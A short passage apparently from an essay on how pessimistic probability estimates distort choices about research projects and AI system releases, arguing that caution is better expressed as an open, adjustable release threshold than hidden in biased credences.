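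Lowering a credence by 0.15 reverses the pattern in the two decisions. Suppose a project like the earlier one has a 0.2 chance of success on an honest estimate. Pursuing it gains 1.0 on average, but a researcher who puts the chance at 0.05 will drop it. Deploying a system with a 0.95 chance of being aligned, again on an honest estimate, gains 0.5 on average, but she will hold it back if she puts the chance at 0.8. In these examples, pessimism loses more expected value when she chooses research than when she decides on releases, and holding a system back never risks the loss of 9.

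That is a reason for caution about releases, but the researcher can be cautious without being pessimistic. Her team could require a credence of 0.97 instead of 0.9 before releasing a system, without changing anyone's estimates. Colleagues can see a threshold, argue about it and change it when the tests improve, which they can't do with a safety margin hidden in her beliefs.
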